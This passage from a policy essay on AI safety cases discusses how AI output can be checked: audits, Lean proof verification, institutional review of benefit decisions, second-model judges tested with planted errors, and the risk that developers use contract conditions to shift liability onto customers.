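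Audits can also miss what happens between visits. Independent auditors had reviewed Buncefield's systems for filling tanks, but the systems were deficient and staff didn't follow them properly. The regulators concluded that an audit has to establish whether people use a system and whether it works. The choice of auditor matters too, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed, so neither the ministry nor the developer should be able to replace an auditor who reports bad news.

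Machine checking is the most promising substitute where an answer is definitely right or wrong. Mathematics is the clearest example. If an AI model writes a proof in code, a program called Lean can check it, accepting it only if every step follows from Lean's rules.

A machine can check every step of such proofs and detect every invalid step, however many proofs the model writes. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove, but this usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

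People still have to check a proof written in ordinary prose, and they can overlook a wrong sign. If the proof were written in Lean, the software would reject any step that the wrong sign made invalid.

Most of what AI writes can't be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Konrad and colleagues distinguish formal checks, which are decisive within a fixed set of rules, from trials and tests, which provide evidence but can miss things. They put decisions about people's rights in another group, which needs institutional checks such as review and appeal. No program can prove that a ministry should reduce a family's benefits, because the family's file may leave out something important and reasonable officials may disagree about what the family needs.

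But a program can check parts of that decision, such as whether the payment matches the official rates or whether the cited regulation exists. Suppose these checks stop half of the 2,000 serious errors in setting B. If officers then stop 6% of the other 1,000, 940 will get through. That is a better result than paying 90 more officers to read everything at the present detection and correction rates would achieve, and the same program can work in other offices that apply the same rules. A ministry with little money should therefore probably automate these checks before it hires more reviewers.

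Using a second AI model to judge the rest is less dependable, because it may share the first model's blind spots. The developer should count the second model's checks in the safety case only after testing it with planted errors, as it would test human reviewers.

### Objections to setting conditions

AI developers can reasonably say that they can't know every setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. Safety application conditions reduce this problem because the developer doesn't have to analyse each setting. For example, a developer might state that its conclusion about benefit decisions holds only if people stop at least half of the serious errors. Each ministry would then have to show that its officers do this.

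This would still be a lot of work for a company with millions of customers. It could start with uses where mistakes do serious harm, and check a sample of customers' evidence. It could also ask customers what they plan to do with the model, since the Buncefield regulators expected suppliers to have "adequate knowledge" of where their equipment would be used.

The approach works much less well for public chatbots and models that anyone can download. A parent who asks a chatbot about a child's fever has no review team that the developer could test, and the developer of a downloadable model may not know who is using it. In both cases, the developer should assume that nobody checks the model's output.

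Conditions might also merely shift liability to customers. A developer could add a page of requirements to its contract, keep selling to customers who can't meet them, and point to that page when something goes wrong. The 61508 Association warns that impressive claims of compliance are worthless if the "small print" cancels them.

The railway rule against giving people duties beyond their control protects well against this. Under it, a developer couldn't make a caseworker responsible for an error that doesn't appear in anything the caseworker sees. A customer's failure to meet a condition also needs to have consequences for the developer, such as having to restrict the product or admit to a higher risk. Otherwise the condition only shifts the blame, and the developer keeps both the sale and its original safety claim.

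More troublingly, strict conditions could keep useful tools out of poor countries, where evidence from the Kenyan clinics suggests AI can help staff make better decisions.

The developer could still sell the model if its safety case gave no credit for checking. It could compare the unchecked model with the service people get now, without pretending that the ministry has reviewers.

Developers may find it cheaper to leave small markets than to collect evidence about them. A test with 500 planted errors could cost nearly as much for a small ministry as for a large hospital group, while the ministry's contract might be worth far less. Developers could reduce the cost by building the test into the product, and aid agencies that pay for AI systems could also pay for the testing.

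Developers should ask rich customers for the same evidence of verification that they ask of others. Otherwise, a small ministry would have to prove that its officers catch errors, while a Wall Street law firm could rely on its reputation. Yet lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, one such firm, missed invented citations despite their training and a separate citation review.
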